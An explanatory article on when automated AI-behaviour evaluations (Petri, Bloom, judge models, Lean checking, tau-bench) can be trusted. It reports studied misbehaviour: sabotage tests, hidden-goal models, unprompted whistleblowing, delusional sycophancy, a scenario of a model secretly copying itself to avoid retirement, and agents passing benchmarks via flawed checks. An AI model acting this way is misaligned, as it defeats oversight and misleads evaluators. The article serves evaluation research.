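# When automated evaluation of AI behaviour can be trusted, and when people must judge

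## How AI systems are used to test other AI systems

Automated evaluation of AI behaviour means using AI models to test how other AI models behave. The models tested are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and increasingly also use tools to search files, run code or send email. A developer about to release such a model wants to know how often it deceives its users, helps with fraud or ignores an explicit instruction. Much of the published evidence on these questions now comes from tests in which one AI model sets up a situation, the model being tested (the target model) responds, and a third model scores the response. These scores are cheap to produce, but how far they can be trusted varies a great deal with the question and with how people check the scoring.

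The approach is only a few years old. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write large sets of test questions for other language models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) used a language model to grade chatbots' answers and compared its judgments with people's.

### Three jobs and four kinds of grader

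A behavioural test involves three jobs: writing the scenario, running it and scoring the transcript. The scenario is the situation that the target model faces, which consists of its instructions, user, tools, data and goal. Running it means playing the user and, if the target model works with tools, supplying whatever the tools return. The transcript is the full record of the run, including tool calls and any visible reasoning. An AI model can do one of these jobs and leave the others to people, so readers learn little from the label "automated" unless they know which jobs it covers. An AI model that runs the test is called an auditor, and one that scores the transcript is called a judge.

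A judge is one of four kinds of grader. The simplest is a code check, a program that passes or fails a result, for example by running software against its tests or comparing a database's contents with the expected contents. It gives the same verdict on the same result every time, but it checks only what its programmer thought of. A judge applies a rubric (written scoring criteria) to the transcript, so it can assess things that no simple program can, such as whether a reply was manipulative.

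People can do the same work, and for many questions they need no special training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses crowd workers for safety evaluation and other tasks. Other questions need a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's tests of biological risk, in which teams wrote reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders rated how feasible each report was, and none scored above 3 out of 10. They also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Someone outside biology probably couldn't make either judgement.

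### One test in Petri, from start to finish

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, has since taken over its development and works on it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Petri 3.0 came with the handover.

A test starts from a seed instruction, a short text in ordinary language that tells the auditor what to investigate. One Anthropic investigation looked at whistleblowing, to find out when a model discloses an organisation's apparent wrongdoing without being asked. The researchers placed the target model in a fictional organisation as an autonomous agent (a model that works through a task on its own). They gave it a dull task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, and buried evidence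 of wrongdoing in the files.

The auditor plans and builds the situation from the seed instruction. It writes the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins), plays the user and defines the tools. In the basic set-up, these tools exist only as text. If the target model asks to open a file, the auditor invents the file's contents and returns them as the tool's result. If the target model tries to email a regulator, the auditor writes a plausible confirmation, but no email is sent. The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach, for instance after the target model has pushed back. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, a run lasts up to 30 turns by default.

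The judge then scores the whole transcript. Petri currently comes with 38 scoring dimensions, which users can cut down or replace. Most describe something bad, such as unprompted sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. A few, such as admirable behaviour, describe something good. The judge gives each dimension a score from 1 to 10, with a written justification that cites particular messages so that a person can check whether the judge read them correctly.

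Finally, people read the transcripts with the most concerning scores. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when researchers tracked the numbers and also read the transcripts carefully. The whistleblowing study shows why one score is not enough. Results changed a lot when the researchers varied one feature of the scenario at a time. GPT-5's mean whistleblowing score (then on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 once the system prompt no longer gave it freedom to act on its own. Someone also had to think of testing plainly harmless "wrongdoing", such as an organisation dumping clean water into the ocean, to discover that some models tried to report that too. Anthropic suggested that these models may respond more to the familiar shape of a story than to any harm in it.

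Anthropic first demonstrated Petri by running 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Even honest work can invite suspicion when a company's tool ranks its own model first, and Anthropic said it handed Petri to Meridian Labs partly to make the tool independent of any AI laboratory.

### Bloom and its threshold

Petri suits a researcher who does not yet know what a model will do. Once a behaviour has turned up, the researcher needs to know how often it occurs, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presented a companion tool for measuring this. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, with example transcripts if the researcher has any, and generates a set of scenarios to test for it. It therefore automates all three jobs, whereas a Petri user still supplies the idea for each scenario.

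Gupta and colleagues used the tool to measure, among other things, delusional sycophancy, in which an AI system validates and worsens a user's psychotic or fantastical beliefs. The tool works in four stages. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and the examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about, which the later stages reuse. In the ideation stage, a model writes scenarios, each specifying the situation, the user, the system prompt and how the behaviour might appear. For delusional sycophancy, the user might believe that they communicate telepathically with their pet. In the rollout stage, an auditor plays the user, for up to five turns in this case, and stops early if it draws out the behaviour. In scenarios with tools, the auditor also makes up the tool results, as in Petri. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from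 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. If 20 out of 100 transcripts reach 7, the rate is 20%. The threshold turns a vague scale into a count but loses information, because a hundred transcripts that all score 6 give the same rate of zero as a hundred that all score 1. It therefore makes sense to look at the average score too, which Bloom can also report. The choice of 7 is a convention. In a different exercise, where a judge scores evidence about a model's internal states, Anthropic counts scores of 6 and above, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Two rates from 10-point scales are therefore comparable only if the thresholds and the rubrics match.

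Changing Bloom's set-up can also change the rate, since the tool writes new scenarios on each run and the auditor adapts to the replies. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the configuration file with any result. They also say Bloom is a poor choice for some questions, such as whether a piece of code works.

### Why laboratories automate

Building such a test by hand is slow. To see how a model behaves as the email assistant of a fictional company, for example, someone has to write the emails and other documents, set up the tools, run the model, read what it did and add up the results. Anthropic argues that the number and complexity of behaviours worth checking now far exceed what researchers can test manually. With automation, Gupta and colleagues conceived, refined and generated the tests for their first release in a few days. The release covered four behaviours on 16 models, with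 three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination, or 19,200 transcripts in total.

The largest published tests of this kind are in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an automated behavioural audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. The sessions were based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and a single session could contain dozens of separate conversations. The web page *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises an earlier round, which had 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 descriptions. In the newer round, the auditors were Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it with reduced safety training, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. In some sessions the auditor could connect the target model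 to real tools on isolated computers, so it did not have to invent every tool result.

A person who spent half an hour on each of those 4,100 sessions would need about 2,050 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, for one model. New models arrive every few weeks. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next pair, on 9 November. Mowshowitz's walk-through shows that the card for that pair also has a section on the automated audit. Each audit also needs scores for older models, because the developer often most wants to see what changed from one release to the next.

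Volume has grown even faster where laboratories search their existing records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the open internet. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Without a model to read them, that many transcripts would realistically go unread.

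Audit scores can be hard to interpret even when the audit is large. In the September audit, the judge scored nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions regardless of topic, so a conversation about personal finance also received a score for political propaganda. Anthropic warns that the absolute values therefore reflect the mix of scenarios and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Suppose, for example, that only 5% of the scenarios give the target model an opportunity to help with fraud. If it helps every time, scoring 10 on those transcripts and 1 on all the others, its average is 1.45 out of 10, which looks reassuring even though the model never refused.

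### Repeatability and validity

A score is repeatable if the same test gives the same number again, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The two are easy to confuse, but a repeatable score can be wrong. Suppose a customer-service agent tells a user that a refund has gone through, although the transcript shows that the refund tool returned an error. The judge relies on the agent's confident closing message, overlooks the error and scores deception at 1 out of 10 on each of five runs. More runs would only make the wrong score look more certain.

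Repeatability is the easier property to test because testing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gupta and colleagues gave several judges the same 50 transcripts five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably more. The researchers also ran each of 50 scenarios five times from the beginning, which tests the target model and the auditor as well as the judge. Scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour gave steady results. The others could give different results from one run to the next, so a single run of one of them is weak evidence about the model.

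Consistent scores can still be wrong, so researchers need an outside standard to check them against. The usual standard is a set of human labels, which are scores that people give to the same transcripts, and Gupta and colleagues compared their judges with such labels. They also planted behaviours to see whether the test would find them. They wrote system prompts that gave a model ten different quirks, such as flattery or excessive deference to users, hid those prompts from the auditor and the judge, and compared the results with those of the same model without the prompt. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the similar scores were correct.

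This is decent evidence of validity, but the case was fairly easy, because a quirk produced by a system prompt is probably more blatant than one that arises by accident in training. The result also depended on the auditor. One quirk made the model increasingly cheerful over a conversation. The quirky and ordinary versions differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale with the other auditors but only about 1 point with GPT-5, so a researcher who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

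## Deciding which questions to automate

An evaluator can often tell before building a test whether its scores are likely to be valid. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*. The group advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading when they design a test, and to ask whether automation would distort what they are trying to measure. Evaluators who have already decided to automate are drawn to things a machine can score easily, and can replace the real question with a convenient proxy. A company that wants to know whether its customer-service agent treats people fairly may end up counting closed tickets, because a program can count them.

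Five questions help with the decision. Do informed people agree on the standard? Is the evidence in the transcript or in the end state (the files, records and other things a run leaves behind)? Can the judge check that evidence? Are simulated consequences enough? What harm would a wrong score do?

### The standard, the evidence and the judge

If a written policy caps refunds at £100, people who read the policy and the transcript will nearly always agree on whether the agent broke it. They will agree less often on whether a reply to a grieving user was too cheerful. A simple way to check how well people agree on a question is to have three knowledgeable people score the same twenty transcripts separately, then compare their scores. Their disagreements may come from loose wording. If so, a better boundary description (a statement of what the target model may and may not do, with borderline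 cases decided in advance) can remove most of them. But people also disagree because they hold different values, as they do about political bias. Better wording won't settle those disagreements, and a judge's score will then reflect one side's view.

The model that writes the scenarios can also bias such a test. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for Bloom and found that Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were largely neutral.

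The next step is to establish where the evidence is. In the refund example from the previous section, the judge overlooked an error message in the transcript, which a better judge would have caught. But no judge that only reads can catch a mistake that the transcript doesn't record. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to score, C is the context supplied with it (such as a rubric) and ŷ is the verdict. If neither x nor C contains the deciding fact, the judge has to guess.

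An automated judge can lack the information it needs in two ways. An agent may report that it has repaired a program, when only the files and a fresh run can show whether it did. Or the verdict may depend on an outside fact that the judge doesn't know, such as whether a dosage matches the current prescribing information. In the second case, the judge may also mark down a valid approach because it is new.

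One remedy is a judge that can investigate. It starts with the same material, chooses a check (rereading a file, querying a database, looking up a guideline), adds the result to that material, and then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. This helps only if the evidence still exists and the judge can access it. You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over ordinary judges. Those benchmarks mostly tested agreement with people's preferences between answers, so the judges may have had little to investigate. If a database record can settle the question, checking it with code is simpler than using an investigating judge.

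A judge may have all the evidence and still lack the ability to assess it. For example, a long mathematical argument can be complete but contain an error that the judge can't find. Gupta and colleagues warned in December 2025 that judge models might not be capable enough to score complex mathematics, working code or genuine task completion reliably. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so part of that warning is probably out of date. The part about task completion is less outdated, because even a more capable judge can't check files it wasn't given.

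### Simulated consequences

Gupta and colleagues accept that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files or dealings with actual people, because its users and tool results are invented.

The problem is worse when a test only describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence about agents. One question they quote casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Choosing the second option shows little more than that the model recognises the right answer.

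Their main objection concerns the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and turns its text into actions. A questionnaire measures the bare model, and anyone who uses the result to predict an agent's behaviour assumes that the scaffold makes no important difference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four differences:

- A questionnaire gives the model a short description that points straight at the moral issue. An agent has to pick the issue out of a mass of other material.
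- A questionnaire usually offers a few set answers, while an agent can build up a harmful action from steps that each look harmless.
- An agent receives feedback and adjusts over many steps.
- The scaffold changes how the model reasons, for instance by prompting it to plan.

They illustrate the first difference with an invented case. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the version an agent might meet, no one asks it anything, and the same news comes in a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and a rival's product.

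The evidence they collect supports the argument, though they call it preliminary. In some of the studies they cite, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another study, a standard form of safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

Petri and Bloom avoid much of this, because the target model actually tries to send the email and the transcript records the attempt. A simulation is usually enough when only the attempt matters, but it isn't enough to establish whether the attempt would have worked, whether a person would have believed the message, or whether a beginner would have got further in a laboratory. The last question requires uplift studies.

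### The cost of a wrong score

A judge can miss a real case or flag a harmless one, and the two mistakes are rarely equally serious. The International Network gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about not wasting time on weak ones. The same error rates could suit only the first employer. In safety testing, a false alarm often takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, while a missed case of sabotage could end up in a released product. That favours a judge that flags too much, provided someone has time to read what it flags.

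How much harm a wrong score does also depends on how people will use it. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank Claude models by self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour oneself when asked to be a neutral judge. They then changed the settings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out as the least biased in nearly every version, so a researcher could safely report that result, but not which model came second.

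### Why Bloom suits sycophancy better than working code

Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom works well for subjective behaviours such as sycophancy, bias and deception, and less well for objective correctness. This looks like the reverse of the usual advice, which is to automate where the criteria are explicit. The International Network, for instance, wants judges to have detailed rubrics. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to judge whether code works, even though few criteria are as explicit.

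Treating the standard and the evidence separately mostly resolves the conflict. Gupta and colleagues define delusional sycophancy in a sentence, though it sounds subjective, and the evidence is whatever the target model wrote to the user, all of which a judge can read. The standard for working code is even clearer, but the evidence comes from running the code, which Bloom doesn't do. The auditor makes up any test results that appear in a Bloom transcript. There is no end state to inspect, so even an excellent judge couldn't tell whether the code works.

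If this explanation is right, a judge should agree with people about subjective traits in clear cases and disagree where the standard is unclear or the material is hard to follow. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of several model judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical ordering), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently on the lowest and highest scores. The few serious disagreements occurred when transcripts were highly technical or when Opus 4.1 and the labellers interpreted borderline behaviour differently.

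That fits, but 40 transcripts is a small sample. The people who built the tool also supplied the labels, and they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the same two models' mistakes. Agreement might be lower with other judges or other people's labels.

An evaluator can sometimes change the answer to one of the five questions by redesigning the test. Sabotage is hard to spot because the saboteur hides it. In Bloom's sabotage test, the target model receives a secret harmful task alongside its ordinary work, and the judge is told about both. The judge then only has to check whether the model carried out a known plan, which is far easier than noticing an unknown one. However, the test measures whether a model can and will sabotage when instructed, and provides no evidence about whether it would do so unprompted.

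Bloom is also a poor choice for an experiment that changes exactly one word between conditions, because its scenarios vary from run to run. For single-turn tests, a researcher can fix the prompts in advance.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case for automation. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The standard is exact, and the file contains all the evidence, which the checker can assess in full without simulating anything.

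Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that, for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to state it for all natural numbers a, b and c. That statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

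Lean accepts the faulty statement as well-formed, but no proof of it will pass. The mistake is fairly harmless because it would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If someone added a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem would be true only because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

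A Lean expert can spot the Fermat error in two lines of code. Other statements are much longer, because Lean's human-checked library doesn't yet define everything they mention. According to Xena, one version of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines to state. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passed the check, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

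OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how easily readers can take a checked proof to cover more than it does. The company published 722 manuscripts, all produced by an internal model, with new results on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Xena's author counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the file covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper might still have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

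OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two relied on the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

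None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal checking works, because there was really only one error across the three papers, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better reason to trust the checker is that a sign error that breaks a step makes the proof fail.

The checker also has to run and be sound. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let the checker accept a false proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a blog post, offers a wager that within a year an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw will pass Comparator, a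 tool for checking Lean proofs, and fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The wager is only a forecast, but it is a useful guide to where people who know the system expect trouble.

Behavioural tests divide the work the same way. The rubric takes the place of the formal statement, and people must confirm that it describes the behaviour they care about before a judge's scores mean much. A judge can also apply a good rubric wrongly, which is a problem mathematicians don't face.

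### Measuring a named behaviour and searching for unknown ones

All five questions assume that the evaluator knows what to look for. But much of an audit involves looking for problems that nobody has identified yet, and automation is less dependable for that.

In 2025 Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested them on models in which researchers had planted a problem, so the right answer was known. One of them, the evaluation agent, takes a description of a behaviour, then designs, codes, runs and analyses a test to measure it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours.

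The investigator agent has the harder job of working out a goal that a model has been trained to pursue and keep secret. It can talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model as it produces text. Working alone under realistic conditions, it succeeded 13% of the time, and it tended to stick to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

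The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target model to look for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many transcripts that might contain a problem, and a person had to read them to find out which ones did.

These percentages come from different tasks, so the gap between 88% and 42% isn't a precise measure of how much harder searching is. It makes sense that searching is harder, though, because a test for a named behaviour comes with a standard to apply, whereas a search involves working out what would count as a problem and then recognising it. If a good test for flattery finds none in 300 varied conversations, that is real evidence about flattery in similar conversations. But when a search finds nothing, the model may be fine or the search may have missed something, as the third agent missed three of the ten behaviours that researchers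 knew were there.

Anthropic gives other reasons for caution. It used the hidden-goal model both to develop the investigator and to test it, which may have inflated the result. As with Bloom's quirks, the planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. The agents also sometimes failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

Researchers can give an automated auditor the hidden-goal puzzle as often as they like, starting from the same point each time, whereas a human team can attempt it only once because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers can therefore run the agent with and without a particular tool and measure whether the tool helps. Anthropic used this method to learn that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to solving the puzzle.

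Later work has strengthened the case for automated measurement in particular, since the quirks that Bloom detected came from this same research. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first and Bloom afterwards, which is sensible as long as people read what the search finds and nobody reports an empty search as showing that the model has no problems.

### Official guidance

The International Network's guidance is the most direct official advice on automated grading, but it covers less than its title suggests. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, mostly multiple-choice or open-ended tests of what a model is capable of. It leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. It also leaves out several whole kinds of evaluation:

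- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- tests of agents that use tools or work on long tasks
- adversarial testing of safeguards
- assessments that need domain experts
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer field.

The guidance excludes Petri and Bloom tests because they measure propensity, and often also because the target model is an agent, but much of its advice still applies to them. The Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to compare a judge's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. It tells them to keep the items they use for tuning separate from those they use for the final result, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs so that others can see how it reached its scores. It treats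 automated tests as a baseline or screening tool to use alongside periodic human review.

The Network based its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. The Network's guidance still links to that draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The two documents overlap heavily. NIST's is more detailed on most points, including agent testing, while the Network's adds advice on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Both focus on capabilities. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a separate draft about uplift.

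An evaluator who wants to know how often a model deceives its users can therefore take sound general methods from these documents, but must decide mostly without their help whether to automate the evaluation. The table applies the five questions to three cases.

| | Does a Lean file prove the paper's theorem? | How often does a chatbot validate delusions? | Does a model help people plan dangerous biological work? |
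|---|---|---|---|
| **Do informed people agree on the standard?** | Yes, once experts accept the formal statement | Mostly, except on borderline replies | Only experts can say |
| **Where is the evidence?** | In the code | In the transcript | In what people achieve with and without the model |
| **Can the judge check it?** | The checker can verify the proof but not the intended meaning | Yes, if its scores match human labels | Only in part |
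| **Are simulated consequences enough?** | Nothing needs simulating | Yes for the replies, no for their effect on a real user | No |
| **What does a wrong score cost?** | Later papers build on a false or misdescribed result | A misleading rate, which a human-labelled sample can expose | Possibly severe harm, or needless restrictions |
| **Who should decide?** | The checker, plus a mathematician who reads the statement | A judge, plus people who check a sample | Domain experts, with human participants to measure uplift |

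## Writing a scenario with clear tools, policies and boundaries

After choosing a question that suits automation, an evaluator needs a scenario in which the judge can answer it. If the scenario's author hasn't decided what the target model may do, the judge has to decide, and readers of the score won't know what the judge decided. In a restricted scenario, the author describes the tools, policies and boundaries fully enough that most readers would agree on what counts as a violation.

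The tools determine what the target model can do, and every use of them leaves a record. The policy states what the model should do. The boundary description explains how to judge borderline cases, and the scenario's author should write it before anyone sees results. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows that a favoured model paid refunds on day 30 has a motive to rule that day 30 met the deadline.

### A refund agent with three tools

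Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its refund agent keeps to the rules. The agent has three tools:

- The order tool takes an order number and returns the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds.
- The manager tool sends a manager an order number, an amount and a reason, and returns an approval or a refusal.
- The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, pays the customer and adds a line to the refund ledger.

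With only these tools, the agent can't send gift cards or change delivery dates, so the shop needs no rules about either. Each tool call has a time and exact inputs, so nobody has to work out from the conversation what the agent did.

The author must also decide whether the tools enforce the policy. If the refund tool returns an error for any unapproved amount over $100, the ledger will never contain an unauthorised refund, and even a reckless agent will get a perfect score if the evaluator checks only the ledger. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent follows the rule can let the payment go through or count the rejected attempts in the log. A shop that only wants to know whether its whole system is safe should leave the block in place. In this example, the refund tool pays whatever amount the agent enters.

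The agent should also have the same tools in the test as it will have in use. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, written for people who test Google's command-line coding agent, forbids contributors from reducing the set of core tools for a test. If the agent has no way to run a dangerous command, the test can't show whether it would have run one.

Finally, the ledger has to exist, so the auditor can't make up the tool results. A small test database of invented orders is enough.

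### A vague policy and a precise one

A busy shop owner might write the policy like this:

> Refund recent orders if the customer has a good reason. Check with a manager before giving a large refund.

A new employee could probably manage with that, because a colleague could explain what "recent" usually means. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, points out that AI agents lack this background and have no supervisor to ask, so different models fill the same gap in different ways. A more precise version might be:

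> Refund an order if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. You may refund up to $100 on an order yourself. A later or larger refund needs a manager's approval first. Tell the customer accurately what you have done.

People could still disagree about a request on the last day, or about a customer who writes that the manager has already agreed. The boundary description settles such cases:

- The day of delivery is day 0. A request that arrives before midnight at the end of day 30, in the shop's time zone, is in time, even if the agent pays on day 31.
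- A refund of exactly $100 needs no approval, and a refund of $100.01 does. The limit covers everything refunded on the order, so two refunds of $75 need approval.
- Only an approval from the manager tool counts. If a customer claims that the manager has agreed, the agent has to check.
- An approval covers only the order and the amount that it names.

The rule is now exact enough for a program. Let *d* be the number of days from delivery to the request, *R* the total refunded on the order including the new refund, and *A* the largest amount that a manager had approved for that order before the agent paid (0 if there was no approval). A refund is allowed if

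(*d* ≤ 30 and *R* ≤ 100) or *R* ≤ *A*.

If the programmer had typed *d* < 30, the check would count every unapproved refund on day 30 as a violation. An agent that correctly paid on the last day would look careless, and readers couldn't tell why from the published score.

The author must also decide how much of this to show the target model. A model that has seen only the policy can't know that the shop adds separate refunds together. If the check marks two refunds of $75 as a violation, it partly measures whether the model guessed how the author reads the policy. The policy needs to include any boundary that a careful reader couldn't otherwise work out from it.

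### What a program, a judge and a person can each find

The table applies both policies to six things the agent might do.

| What the agent did | Under the vague policy | Under the precise policy | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded $80 on a request made on day 30 | Depends on "recent" | Allowed | Code check |
| Refunded exactly $100 without asking the manager | Depends on "large" | Allowed | Code check |
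| Refunded $140 because the customer wrote that the manager had agreed | Unclear | Violation | Code check |
| Refunded $75 twice on one order without asking the manager | Unclear | Violation | Code check |
| Told a customer that the manager had refused, without having asked | No rule | Violation | Judge |
| Turned away a customer who had been in hospital until day 33, without asking the manager | Depends on "good reason" | No rule broken, but perhaps the wrong decision | Person |

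For the first four cases, the program reads the ledger, the order records and the log of approvals, then works out *d*, *R* and *A* for each refund. It is especially useful when a customer claims to have the manager's agreement, because it looks only for an approval in the log. A convincing message might mislead a judge for the same reason that it misled the agent.

Detecting the false statement about the manager requires a judge. A program can confirm that the agent never called the manager tool, but it can't reliably detect whether the agent's reply implied otherwise, because the agent could phrase this in many ways. The judge's task is fairly easy if it receives the reply together with the list of tool calls the agent made.

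The policy lets a manager approve a late refund, but it doesn't specify when the agent should refer a case to the manager. The manager in the test is a script or another AI model, so its approval would show that the agent followed the procedure, not that the customer deserved an exception. Someone responsible for the shop's customers has to decide whether the hospital case deserves one.

### Comparing the final database with the expected one

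The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench, from the company Sierra. An AI model plays an airline or shop customer, following written instructions, and the agent being tested must handle the request using its tools and a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also require the agent's reply to contain particular information.

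In the refund example, a customer might ask on day 12 for an $80 refund. The expected ledger contains one new line, for $80 on that order. The agent passes if the ledger matches, whether it is brief or chatty and however many times it looks up the order. Scoring therefore takes little effort, is repeatable, and doesn't require a judge to interpret anything.

The comparison also discards information, such as the order of events. If the agent pays $140 and gets the manager's approval only afterwards, the final records can be the same as if it had asked first. The log shows the order, so a check on the procedure has to use the log too.

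*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check gives a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task.

Tau-bench includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, which could book flights, scored about 35%. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the scoring program searched the reply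 for text copied from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass.

Flaws like tau-bench's are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent tests and found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. Using a judge doesn't remove the problem. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply where the right answer was "N/A". In CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit weaknesses in web software, one of the checks looked for a SLEEP command in the database log. An agent could pass by putting the word in a query without the command ever running, which raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Errors can also lower scores. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the live websites they used had changed, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low on that part of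 the test.

Several items on the checklist that Zhu and colleagues drew up apply directly to the refund agent:

- The expected results should include every acceptable final state. If the shop is equally happy to refund the delivery charge or keep it, the check must accept both amounts.
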